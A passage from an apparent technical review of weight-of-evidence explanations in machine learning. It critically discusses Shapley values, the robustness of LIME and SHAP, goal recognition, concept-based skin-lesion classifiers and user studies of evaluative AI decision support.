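Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicted diabetes progression. Seven of its ten features had no influence on the output, yet all seven received nonzero conditional Shapley values. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model depends on a feature it was supposed to leave out.

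Researchers disagree about which kind of Shapley value to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that interventional values depend on the model's output for inputs that never occur. For example, an input might combine an ear temperature of 40 °C with a forehead temperature of 36 °C, and the model's output for such a patient may be meaningless.

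Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. In the first, a bank's model predicts whether applicants will fail to repay a loan. When Chen and colleagues changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average value, the predicted risk fell much further if they had picked the features by interventional scores. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because its interventional scores measure exactly the effect of such a change, but that effect is also what a rejected applicant wants to know.

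In the second example, researchers want to find out which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a group of related ones. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to related genes that the model had left out. Another solution was to train a different kind of model that spread its coefficients over related genes.

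The same distinction applies to weights of evidence. A weight of 2.2 for x₂ is a fault for someone who wants to know how the model works or how to change its prediction. But it describes the data correctly, since anyone who knows only that x₂ is on should expect the model to predict class 1 nine times in ten. This information can help a bank that leaves ethnicity out of its model, because a large weight for ethnicity would show that the model's decisions still differ between ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar use for conditional Shapley values, though they note that a simple analysis of correlations would also work.

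You cannot tell from the weight alone which of the two situations applies. A program could check by changing each feature while keeping the others fixed, and mark the features that never change the output. Without such a check, a statement like "the model relied on x₂" is not justified.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Two nearly identical patients should usually get similar explanations, but *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that LIME and SHAP do not always provide them. Both gave stable scores for a linear model, but their scores for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) explains that LIME can give different scores even for the same input, because it creates a new random set of variations each time it runs.

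The 2018 paper measures sensitivity by the local Lipschitz constant. For an input x₀ with explanation E(x₀), this is

L(x₀) = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖ for inputs x near x₀

A large L means a small change in the input can change the explanation a lot. An L near zero means the explanation hardly changes when the input changes. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prefer values below 1, but not too close to 0, in most settings.

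A 2021 paper compared weights of evidence with LIME and SHAP scores for Gaussian naive Bayes classifiers trained on standard datasets, repeating each comparison ten times. On all but one dataset, the weights were on average at least as close to the ideal of 1 as the LIME and SHAP scores.

This is a weak argument for the weights, because L depends on the units. In the example with temperatures, the weight rises by 1 per degree Celsius, so L is 1, but in Fahrenheit L is 0.56. Scores in log-odds and scores in probabilities also have different scales, so comparing L with 1 for both favours whichever happens to have the right scale. The 2018 paper used L only to compare methods with each other.

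By Lemaire and colleagues' formula, the Shapley value of the log-odds in naive Bayes is the weight minus a constant. The constant cancels when one explanation is subtracted from another, so exact Shapley values would have the same L as the weights. Any difference between the two in the 2021 test must come from using another output, such as probabilities, or from errors in estimating the SHAP scores, and is not a general advantage of weighing evidence.

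A less robust method can also be more accurate. When Rahnama and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on naive Bayes, LIME had by far the highest L, meaning it was the least robust, but its scores came closest to the weights of evidence on two of three similarity measures.

### Weighing the evidence from LIME and SHAP

Eddie Conti and colleagues use weight of evidence for a different purpose in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, published in September 2026. They treat a statement such as "sex and ticket class are the relevant features" as the hypothesis and repeated runs of LIME or SHAP on the same case as the evidence.

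Each run selects the features with the highest scores. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is the share of runs that select exactly the features it names. The prior probability of a hypothesis that names r features is 1/2ʳ, because every feature is assumed to be equally likely to be relevant or not. A hypothesis that names two features therefore has prior odds of 1 to 3. If 40 of 50 runs select those two features, the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the weight is log(4 × 3), or 2.48.

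If every run selects the features named in the hypothesis, the posterior odds and the weight are infinite, and if no run does, the weight is minus infinity. In the first experiment, a random forest predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and the hypothesis named sex and ticket class, which historians consider decisive. Of 50 passengers, LIME gave an infinite weight for 27 and a finite positive weight for the other 23. SHAP gave the same scores in every run, so its weight was infinite for 23 passengers and minus infinity for 27. SHAP's weight thus shows only whether its top two features were sex and ticket class. Other top features are not necessarily wrong, because a feature such as age may matter more for a particular passenger than for passengers in general.

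The second experiment used artificial data with three informative features and seven redundant ones, made by mixing the informative features with random noise. When there was little noise, LIME's top three features matched the random forest's own ranking much better than they matched the three informative features. When noise made up 70 per cent or more of the redundant features, LIME's top three matched both about equally well. Conti and colleagues conclude that the forest relied on redundant features until these became too noisy. This is reasonable, but with little noise the redundant features contain nearly the same information as the informative ones, so a model that uses them is not making an error.

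Between 50 and 70 per cent noise, LIME's scores agreed more with the informative features than with the model they were supposed to explain. At 65 per cent noise, a smaller kernel width narrowed this gap. Conti and colleagues suggest that LIME had been sampling too large an area around each case to follow the model's curved boundary.

The third experiment had no outside standard. The hypothesis consisted of the features that together accounted for 80 per cent of the average scores over all runs, so the weight measured how often single runs agreed with the average. The table shows how many of the 50 cases in each dataset had infinite weights.

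| Dataset | LIME, +∞ | LIME, −∞ | SHAP, +∞ | SHAP, −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Mobile phone prices | 0 | 5 | 41 | 0 |
| Customer churn | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

SHAP was clearly more consistent than LIME. For five of the mobile phones, no single run of LIME selected the same features as the average of its runs. Conti and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the weight tends to infinity as the scores vary less and less between runs. When they gave LIME more samples per run on the diabetes data, its scores varied less and the weights rose, as the theorem predicts.

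An infinite weight here results partly from the small number of runs and does not establish certainty. A method that selects the same features 99 per cent of the time has a 61 per cent chance of doing so in all 50 runs. The correction that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used for probabilities of 0 and 1 would limit the weight to about 5.0 for a hypothesis with two features. It would also allow averages to include these cases.

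A more serious problem is that the prior and the posterior are probabilities of different events. The prior of 1/2ʳ is the probability that the named features are relevant, whether or not others are too. The posterior counts only runs that select exactly those features. In the third experiment, where the number of selected features can vary, a run that selects all the named features plus one more fits the hypothesis used for the prior but counts against it in the posterior.

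In the first two experiments, every run selects a fixed number of features, but the prior includes combinations that no run could produce. The artificial data had ten features, and there are 120 ways to choose three of them. A method that chose three at random would select the right ones once in 120 runs on average, which should count as no evidence and give a weight of zero. With a prior of 1/8, the weight is −2.83. A prior of 1/120 would correct this.

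Conti and colleagues say that other priors are possible and that requiring an exact match may be too strict. Counting every run that includes the named features would make the two events match in the third experiment. Even then, the posterior would be the probability that LIME or SHAP selects certain features, not that those features matter to the model. A method that makes the same mistake in every run gets an infinite weight for consistency. Fifty identical runs of SHAP provide no more evidence about the model than one, because repeated evidence has a weight of zero under Good's rule.

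## Weights for an agent's actions and for concepts in images (2023–2026)

A patient's temperature is a single entry in a table, so a program can look up how common it is in each class. A ship's course or a photograph of a mole is harder to weigh, because someone must first decide what counts as one piece of evidence. Researchers have weighed the single actions that make up behaviour and the concepts that appear in images, such as irregular streaks in a mole.

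### Inferring a goal from a route

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far. In *Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023) proposed explaining these inferences by the weight of evidence each action gives for one goal over another.

They tested the idea on an algorithm called Mirroring, which uses a planner, a program that finds the best sequence of actions for reaching a goal. For each possible goal, the planner finds the best plan from the starting point and the best way to continue from the agent's current position. Mirroring then adds the continuation to the actions already taken. If the combined plan is hardly longer than the best plan from the start, the goal remains plausible.

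Their example is a grid of 45 cells in rows of nine, with three possible goals. The agent starts at cell 19, at the left end of the middle row, moves right seven times to cell 26, and then moves up to cell 17. The published probabilities fit a rule that first gives each goal a score. The score is the length of the shortest route from the start to that goal, divided by the length of the shortest route to it that includes the moves so far. Each goal's probability is its score divided by the sum of the scores.

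The figures match shortest routes of 6, 9 and 10 moves to goals 1, 2 and 3. The first four moves lie on a shortest route to every goal, so the goals remain equally probable. The fifth move takes the agent past the turning for goal 1, which makes the route to that goal two moves longer because the agent would have to come back. The scores are then 6/8, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.27, 0.36 and 0.36.

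| Latest move | Route to goal 1, in moves | Probability of goal 1 | Probability of goal 2 | Probability of goal 3 | Log-odds of goal 2 against goal 1 | Weight of the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, right | 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, right | 8 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| 6, right | 10 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 | +0.23 |
| 7, right | 12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | +0.18 |
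| 8, up | 14 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.85 | +0.16 |

Since the goals were equally probable at the start, the log-odds in each row equal the total weight of all the moves so far. The planner provides the likelihoods, which a clinic would instead estimate from its records.

However, the algorithm derives its likelihood ratios from route lengths, not observed frequencies. After eight moves, the route to goal 1 is 14/6, or about 2.3, times as long as necessary, and the algorithm uses this number as a likelihood ratio. Agents heading for goal 2 may not behave like this 2.3 times as often as agents heading for goal 1. Once the agent had walked well past goal 1, most people would probably give that goal a probability much lower than 0.19. The weights explain the algorithm's probabilities, but checking whether those probabilities are calibrated would require data on real agents.

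### A missing subtraction

The last column of the table is not in the paper. Alshehri and colleagues use the log-odds in the column before it as the weight of each move. They justify this by assuming that the goals have equal prior probabilities, so the prior log-odds they would subtract are zero.

That is correct for the first informative move but not for later ones. After the fifth move, goal 2 is already more probable than goal 1, and the weight of the sixth move is the change from that point, 0.51 − 0.28 = 0.23. The method extends the framework of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, who state that each new piece of evidence must be weighed given the earlier ones. A longer paper by Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, derives the correct formula in an appendix but then drops the prior term for the same reason.

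The omission reverses the ranking of the moves. The eighth move counts most in favour of goal 2 over goal 1 under the published score and the fifth counts least, but the fifth counts most under weight of evidence. Each later detour also adds two moves to the route, but two extra moves matter less when the route is already long.

### Answering "why" and "why not"

A route can contain hundreds of moves, so the program has to choose which to mention. To find out how people choose, the researchers asked 36 people to explain their guesses about a player's goal in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to marked places. They collected 828 usable explanations and compared them with 132 predictions by professional commentators on the strategy game StarCraft. Both groups often justified a guess by pointing to a single telling action, which the researchers call an observational marker. For example,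 one participant inferred the goal because the player was above a box, ready to push it down.

The program imitates this habit. To explain why it predicted a goal, it names the action with the highest score for that goal against an alternative. To explain why it did not predict the alternative, it names the action with the lowest score. It also uses the planner to find what an agent pursuing the alternative would have done at that point.

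In the grid, the answer to "why goal 2?" is that the agent moved up from cell 26 to cell 17. The answer to "why not goal 1?" is that it moved right from cell 23 to cell 24, whereas it would have moved up to cell 14 if it were heading for goal 1.

The rule behind these two sensible-sounding answers is odd. The weight for goal 2 against goal 1 is the weight for goal 1 against goal 2 with the sign reversed, so the fifth move is both the strongest reason to believe in goal 2 rather than goal 1 and the strongest reason to reject goal 1 in favour of goal 2. The eighth move is the best answer only when the alternative is goal 3, because it is the only move that separates goals 2 and 3.

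The published rule gives different answers because its scores are running totals. If the evidence for a goal keeps growing, the latest action always has the highest total, and the action that first separated the two goals has the lowest. This makes the "why not" answers better than the definition suggests, since the first step away from a goal is often a good reason to reject it. The "why" answers are less reliable because the latest action may not be informative.

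### Computation and comparison with annotators

The explanations take little time to compute. Alshehri and colleagues ran the method on 182 problems from eight standard sets. Recognizing and explaining a goal took an average of 0.14 seconds in the simplest set and 222 seconds in the hardest. Explanation added between 1.5 and 45 per cent to the time for recognition alone, and the 45 per cent increase was only a fifth of a second. Most of the added time went into planning what the agent would have done instead.

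Three graduate students then marked the one or two most important actions in each of 15 Sokoban scenarios. The program's answers fully matched their combined choices in 11 scenarios for "why", 14 for "why not", and 11 for what the player would have done instead.

One disagreement shows the effect of the running totals. For a player who had made eight moves, the program ranked the moves for the "why" question in reverse order, from the eighth to the second. The annotators chose the second move as an answer to both questions, with the seventh as another answer to "why". Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have confused the two questions, but a correct weight of evidence would lead one to expect the same move for both.

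When the researchers later showed the annotators both explanations for the disputed scenarios, all three preferred the program's. This is some evidence that the program's rule is better, but three people are too few to settle the question.

### Tests with Sokoban players and ships

In another experiment, people watched six short clips of a Sokoban player and predicted the player's goal. Everyone saw the algorithm's predictions, and half also saw explanations. The 2023 paper reports 60 participants and a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between the two groups' prediction scores. The 2024 paper describes the same experiment but reports 65 participants and a p-value of 0.03, although its ratings of the explanations match the 2023 paper's to two decimal places. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

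Both versions favour the group with explanations. That group also rated the algorithm as more reliable and safer, but its ratings of predictability and confidence were not significantly higher. The researchers conclude that better understanding leads to trust. The experiment does not establish this, because the explanations could have increased trust directly. It also had no group that saw another kind of explanation, so it cannot show that choosing actions by weight was what helped.

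The largest study, in the 2024 paper, was a harder test in which 280 people judged where a ship was heading and whether to send the Coast Guard to intercept it for illegal activity. Each participant saw eight scenarios. One group had no help, and another saw the algorithm's predictions. A third group also saw the actions with the highest and lowest scores, and a fourth saw those actions together with what the ship would have done if it had been pursuing another goal.

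For the ship's destination, the researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth. People who saw only the predictions were less accurate than people with no help. People who also saw the full explanation were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the predictions, but their advantage over people with no help was not significant (p = 0.1).

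The effects on reliance were mixed:

- **Over-reliance.** Showing the selected actions alone made people follow wrong predictions more often. Adding what the ship would otherwise have done removed this increase, but the paper reports no significant improvement over predictions without explanations.
- **Under-reliance.** People with the full explanation rejected correct predictions less often than either of the other groups that saw predictions.

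For the Coast Guard decision, the four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the explanations had no significant effect on reliance. The groups with explanations took longer.

These results are a reason not to show a few pieces of evidence without anything to compare them with. They are weaker evidence about weights of evidence themselves, because participants read sentences about selected actions rather than seeing the weights, and the program selected those actions by running totals. A version that subtracted the earlier log-odds would sometimes select different actions, and nobody has yet compared the two versions.

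### Describing an image by concepts

The weight of a single pixel in a photograph means nothing to a doctor. Grouping pixels into squares, as in the 2019 demonstration with handwritten digits, shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an image by a small number of concepts and weighs each concept as evidence for or against each diagnosis.

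They apply this to dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. A neural network trained on such images turns each one into a long list of numbers, with 2,048 entries in one of the networks they used. They offer two ways to derive concepts from this list.

The first way uses a method called Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), which needs no labels. ICE looks for patterns that recur across images and describes each image as a combination of a few of them. The developer chooses the number of patterns, and the demonstration uses eight. The program calls these unnamed concepts "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". For each one, it marks the relevant part of the patient's image and shows five training images with the same feature. The user has to work out what the images have in common.

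The other way starts from concepts that dermatologists already use, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil. The main image collection lacks labels for these concepts, so Le and colleagues learned 12 of them from a separate, labelled collection. For each concept, they took 50 images with it and 50 without it, and found the direction in the network's list of numbers that best separated the two groups. An image's score for the concept depends on how far it lies in that direction. This method is called a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) because all the information used for the diagnosis has to pass through the concepts.

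In both cases, Le and colleagues replace the network's final layer, which would normally turn the numbers into a diagnosis, with a naive Bayes calculation of weights of evidence. A concept's score is a continuous measurement, so the program can calculate a weight of evidence for it as it would for a patient's temperature.

In the web application, EvaSKan, the user uploads an image and selects one of seven diagnoses, and the program shows the concepts that count for and against it. The user can then select another diagnosis and compare. Following Miller's idea of evaluative AI, the program does not recommend a diagnosis.

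### What the concepts lose

Reducing 2,048 numbers to eight concepts could easily discard important information. Le and colleagues tested whether it did with three neural networks, using 7,000 training images and 140 test images, 20 for each diagnosis. They measured precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of actual cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over 20 runs.

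| Network | Original | Eight unlabelled concepts with weights | Labelled concepts, original final layer | Labelled concepts with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 64.2 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| ResNet152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 74.1 |

Scores hardly fall with unlabelled concepts. They fall by 0.8 to 4.0 points with labelled concepts, for which weights of evidence work better than the concept model's usual final layer. The standard deviations of these scores across runs were about 5 to 10 points, so 20 runs are too few to distinguish most of the small losses from chance.

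In all three networks, the unlabelled concepts lowered precision and raised recall, a change in the type of error that the F1 score does not show. For ResNet50, precision fell from 78.2 to 72.8 per cent, while recall rose from 76.8 to 79.4 per cent. For cancer, that means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, which may or may not be better overall.

The ResNeXt50 version scored 73.2 with only five unlabelled concepts, well below the original network. With seven it did about as well as the original, and adding more, up to 40, did not improve scores further. A short list of evidence may therefore be enough for this task.

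The weights explain the new classifier exactly, since it makes its predictions by adding them up, but they may not explain the original network's predictions. Le and colleagues argue that the similar scores indicate that the evidence is accurate. This claim is too strong, because two classifiers that each classify 80 per cent of images correctly can disagree about as many as 40 per cent of them.

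They also explain only the step from concepts to diagnosis. If the network wrongly detects irregular streaks, the weight will still measure how much that mistake contributed to the diagnosis. Concept models often fail to connect a concept to the right part of an image, so the highlighted regions need a separate check.

Naive Bayes may also count some evidence from the labelled concepts twice. The list contains both regular and irregular streaks, and both typical and atypical pigment networks. The concepts in each pair are likely to be closely related, but naive Bayes counts each in full.

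A concept can also have a large weight for the wrong reason. In their study of house prices, Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a skin image, which a clinician should ignore even if its weight is high. They propose multiplying each weight by an importance factor, which would be zero for hair. The Glasgow group also multiplied weights by a factor, but derived it from data rather than from an expert's judgement. A concept display makes such corrections possible because a doctor can recognize hair in the example images. However, the corrected total no longer matches the model's prediction, so the program should show both.

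Good benchmark scores do not guarantee good results in a clinic either. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reports on a study in which AI models for skin lesions performed worse in realistic settings than in earlier benchmark tests. They matched clinicians with dermatology training but were less accurate than experienced experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* reports no test with users.

### Are a concept model's coefficients weights of evidence?

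EvaSKan lets the user choose a diagnosis but not correct the evidence. A prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) lets the user do both. It is based on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how people make sense of a situation, in which they revise their hypotheses to fit the data and also see the data differently in light of a hypothesis.

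The prototype uses a concept bottleneck model trained from the start to predict seven dermatological concepts and to base its diagnosis on them. It suggests a few plausible diagnoses and lists supporting and contradicting concepts for each. A doctor who disagrees with a concept can change it, and the program then updates the diagnoses. The doctor can also mark a suspicious area, add a diagnosis, or move a concept from one list to the other. Blue points show evidence the doctor has confirmed, and grey points show unchecked evidence.

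Zheng and colleagues take the lists from the weights in the model's final layer. In a neural network, a "weight" is a coefficient that multiplies an input, so the shared name doesn't make it a weight of evidence. Most such layers calculate a score for each diagnosis by adding a constant to the sum of each concept's value times its coefficient, then convert the scores into probabilities. If the prototype's layer works this way, its coefficients are not weights of evidence, for two reasons.

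Only differences between the diagnoses' coefficients affect the probabilities. Suppose the coefficients for irregular streaks are +0.4 for melanoma, −0.8 for an ordinary mole and +0.9 for a keratosis. Subtracting 0.6 from all three gives −0.2, −1.4 and +0.3. The model's predictions stay the same for every patient, but irregular streaks now count as evidence against melanoma instead of for it. Training often favours small coefficients, which in effect picks one version, but the sign then depends on a comparison with the average of all the diagnoses. Comparing two named diagnoses would avoid the problem, because the difference between melanoma and an ordinary mole is 1.2 in both versions.

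The other reason, which also applied to logistic regression, is that the coefficient of a concept that is either present or absent reflects the difference between the weights of its presence and its absence, not either weight alone.

For editing, though, a doctor needs this difference. If the doctor changes irregular streaks from absent to present, the log-odds of melanoma against an ordinary mole rise by 1.2. A useful display could show weights of evidence to explain the current diagnosis and coefficients to show how a correction would change it. Zheng and colleagues plan a study with dermatologists but have not reported one.

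### Saliency maps, tissue slides and text

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Parola, Alfeo and Cimino, 2026) measures whether concepts are present or absent in such explanations and calculates their weight of evidence for a set of predicted classes. This differs from weighing concepts in the image itself, because a wheel may be visible in a photograph but absent from the highlighted area. If maps highlighted a wheel for 60 per cent of the images classified as vehicles and 5 per cent of the others, a highlighted wheel would have a weight of log 12, or about 2.5. That weight would depend on both the classifier and the saliency method, so an error in the map could change it.

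*BayesPath* (2026) applies log-odds to microscope slides of tissue. These slides are too large to examine at once, so a program looks at a limited number of views, starting with a small picture of the whole slide. Each view produces a vote for one diagnosis, and the vote has a log likelihood ratio for any two candidate diagnoses. *BayesPath* gives each view an equal share of the weight when combining these ratios, because it assumes that only one view carries the evidence and that any view is equally likely to be the one. Adding the ratios in full would assume that the views are independent.

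Suppose the program may look at ten views, and all ten produce a vote that is four times as likely under one diagnosis as under the other. Adding the ten weights of 1.39 would give 13.9, which multiplies the odds by about a million. With equal shares, the total is 1.39, the same as for one view. The order of the views makes no difference, unlike the order of a patient's symptoms when a program weighs each symptom given the ones before it. The smaller total seems sensible for ten pictures of the same tumour, but the method would give too little weight to separate signs of disease in different views.

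*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies weight of evidence to text. A language model reads the results of earlier studies one at a time and, after each, estimates the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a type of cell. The weight of each result is the model's log-odds after reading it minus the log-odds before, a subtraction that the goal recognition papers leave out. If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and then to 0.75, the two results have weights of +0.85 and +0.25. Using log-odds allows comparison between models that started with different probabilities for the hypothesis.

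These weights measure how much each result changes the model's probability, which may not be how much it should. A language model doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, so it might reach a different final probability if it read the same results in reverse. Even the total weight would then depend on the order. Repeating the test with the results shuffled would show how large this effect is.

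## Tests with people who must make a decision (2024–2026)

The 2021 interviews showed that most of the ten practitioners could read weights of evidence well enough to answer questions about a classifier. They did not test whether the weights help people make better decisions, for example by noticing when the classifier is wrong. Several experiments since 2024 come closer to testing this. Most build on evaluative AI, Tim Miller's proposal for what a decision-support program should show.

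### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster, like most programs that explain their predictions, always tells you what to do and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you mention.

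Miller sees two problems with programs that recommend a decision. People find it hard to know how far to trust a recommendation, so they follow wrong ones (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance). A recommendation also draws attention to a single option, and the program has little to offer someone who doubts the recommendation. In evaluative AI, the user chooses a hypothesis and the program shows the evidence for and against it, but need not recommend anything. Because this takes time, Miller intends it for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable.

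Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster when asked to choose. This is weak evidence about which friend would lead them to better decisions. Miller also cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that reduced over-reliance were the ones participants liked least.

Weights of evidence fit the proposal because one can calculate them for any hypothesis, including those the model rejects, and their signs show which features support it and which count against it. The sequential explanations of 2021 fit less well because every step is meant to justify the predicted class. But SHAP can also produce signed scores for every class, so the signs alone are no reason to prefer weights of evidence.

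### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues, including Miller, tested the idea in a 2024 study of house prices. Participants judged whether a house had a low, medium or high sale price from six features: quality of construction, age, location, fireplaces, kitchen quality and central air conditioning. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier supplied the predictions and the weights. Each weight compared one price class with the other two combined, so the sums of the weights may not match the classifier's log-odds.

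The researchers recruited 302 people online and assigned them at random to three groups. The first saw the classifier's prediction and the weights for the predicted class. The second saw the same weights, but not the prediction or the name of the class they referred to. The third saw the weights for all three classes, but not the prediction.

Each participant judged 12 houses, dividing 100 points among the three classes for each one. Participants did not know that the classifier was right about six houses and wrong about six, with high confidence for three houses in each group and low confidence for the other three.

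Le and colleagues scored the decisions with a version of the Brier score. They expressed the points a participant gave to the chosen class as a fraction, then subtracted 1 if the choice was right or 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of the squared differences, so lower is better.

| | Prediction and its weights | Those weights alone | Weights for all three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
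| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The group with all the weights had a significantly better Brier score than either other group. Compared with the group with recommendations, it agreed with wrong predictions much less often and rejected right ones somewhat more often. Both differences were significant. The groups did not differ significantly in the time they took, although one had three sets of weights to read.

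Every group's average Brier score was worse than 0.25, which a person would get by always giving 50 points to the chosen class, however many answers were right. People can also improve (lower) their scores without getting more answers right. Someone who is right about half the houses scores 0.29 by giving 70 points to each choice and 0.26 by giving 60. The researchers conclude that seeing all the weights made people confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, but being less confident about every answer could produce the same improvement.

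"Over-reliance" also needs careful interpretation here, because two of the groups never saw the prediction. Someone choosing a class at random would agree with a wrong prediction a third of the time. Every group received some help, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 53 per cent came from the weights and how much from mistakes people would have made anyway.

### What the participants said they did

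In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained each choice in writing. Le and colleagues sorted 1,031 usable explanations by whether people had used the weights or only the features of the house and their own knowledge.

People who saw a recommendation tended to check it against the features. One overruled the classifier because the house was very old. People who saw weights for an unnamed class often ignored them, understandably, since a weight cannot be interpreted without knowing which hypothesis it supports. The group that saw all the weights used them more than either of the other groups did on ten of the 12 houses.

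Those people also noticed when the evidence was close. For one house, the weights for low and medium were about equal. A participant wrote that the low price had stronger indicators on both sides and that a large negative weight for age decided the matter in favour of medium. This person had compared the longest bars instead of adding them all up. Hiding the classifier's recommendation conceals little, because people can usually recover it, or something close to it, by adding the weights for each class. When the classes are equally common, the largest total usually belongs to the predicted class.

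### Deceptive evidence

For another house, all the weights for a medium price were positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant who saw the three sets of weights chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and name it as the main remaining problem. The display worked as intended, since participants understood the weights and followed them. But weights that describe a classifier correctly also reproduce its mistakes. Nothing on the screen could have shown participants that this was a mistake, so they could have resisted it only by using knowledge of houses that the classifier lacked.

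The experiment made such cases unusually common. A prediction counted as confident if the entropy of the classifier's probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) was below 0.3. In natural logarithms, this requires a probability of at least 0.91 for the predicted class. A calibrated classifier would be wrong about fewer than one in ten such houses, but the classifier in the experiment was wrong about three of the six.

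### How accurate must the model be?

A classifier that is wrong half the time is useful for studying over-reliance, because it gives people many chances to accept a wrong prediction. But it also favours any display that makes people agree with the classifier less often. The published rates allow a rough estimate of the results with a more accurate classifier.

Suppose the classifier is right in a proportion p of cases. Agreement is well placed when a person accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one, which happens in this proportion of cases:

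p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance)

With the unrounded rates, this gives

- 0.822p + 0.261(1 − p) for the recommendation, and
- 0.756p + 0.467(1 − p) for the weights of all three classes.

The second is larger when 0.206(1 − p) > 0.066p, that is, when p is less than 0.206/0.272, or about 0.76. Showing all the weights therefore leads to better-placed agreement only if the classifier is right less than about 76 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, as in the experiment, the figures are 61 per cent for all the weights and 54 per cent for the recommendation. At 90 per cent, they are 73 and 77 per cent.

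Because participants varied so much, the break-even point could plausibly lie anywhere from about 60 to 95 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the rates at which people accept right and wrong predictions would stay the same with a better classifier, but these rates may change once people learn from experience how good it is.

Well-placed agreement also differs from accuracy, because a person who rejects a wrong prediction may then choose the wrong one of the two remaining price classes. If half of these rejections led to the right class, as they would by guessing, the break-even point for accuracy would fall to about 61 per cent. With such guessing, the group in the experiment that saw all the weights would have been right about 49 per cent of the time, and the group with recommendations about 48 per cent. Better guesses would widen the gap. The paper reports Brier scores rather than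 the share of correct answers, so the true figures may differ.

Le and colleagues describe the rise in under-reliance as small, and it is small compared with the fall in over-reliance. But people using a good classifier have far more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. In a hospital whose program is right 95 times in 100, the rise in under-reliance could easily matter more than the fall in over-reliance.

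### What the experiment compared

The group with all the weights saw more evidence than the group with recommendations and did not see the prediction. A group that saw the prediction and all three sets of weights would have separated the effects of these two differences. The comparison with the second group has a similar problem, because those participants saw fewer weights and did not know what the weights were for.

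No group saw SHAP or LIME scores for all three classes. The experiment therefore supports showing every hypothesis, but it is not evidence that weight of evidence works better than other signed scores.

It also did not test classes of unequal frequency, where weights of evidence have the clearest advantage. The researchers balanced their data to contain 640 houses of each class and trained the classifier on 80 per cent of them, so every class had prior log-odds of about −0.69, and people could ignore the priors without making worse decisions. If some classes were rare and others common, showing only the weights would encourage people to neglect base rates, and it would be useful to know whether showing the prior next to the weights prevents this.

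### Weights that users adjust

One participant who was choosing between medium and high discounted negative weights for kitchen quality and fireplaces because these mattered less than construction, age and location. The importance factors that Le and colleagues proposed for cases like hair in skin images, written γ, allow for such judgements:

total weight = γ₁W₁ + γ₂W₂ + … + γₙWₙ

The participants did not set any factors in the program. The formula is a model of what people do in their heads.

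Multiplying a weight by γ raises its likelihood ratio to the power γ. A fever has a ratio of 4, so a doctor who halves its weight in effect treats a fever as twice as common among flu patients as among others, although it is four times as common in the clinic's records. The doctor may have a good reason. If the program counts the same fever twice, halving both weights restores the correct total. The records may also come from a different hospital, or a feature may reflect only how someone collected the data.

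A general feeling that a feature is unimportant is a poor reason to adjust its weight, because the weight already measures how well the feature distinguishes the hypotheses and will be near zero if the feature hardly matters. The house-price participant may still have been right, because kitchen quality probably overlaps with quality of construction, and naive Bayes counts both in full. But the same adjustment would be a mistake if the two were unrelated, and the user can't tell from the display whether they are.

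### Testing the skin-cancer tool

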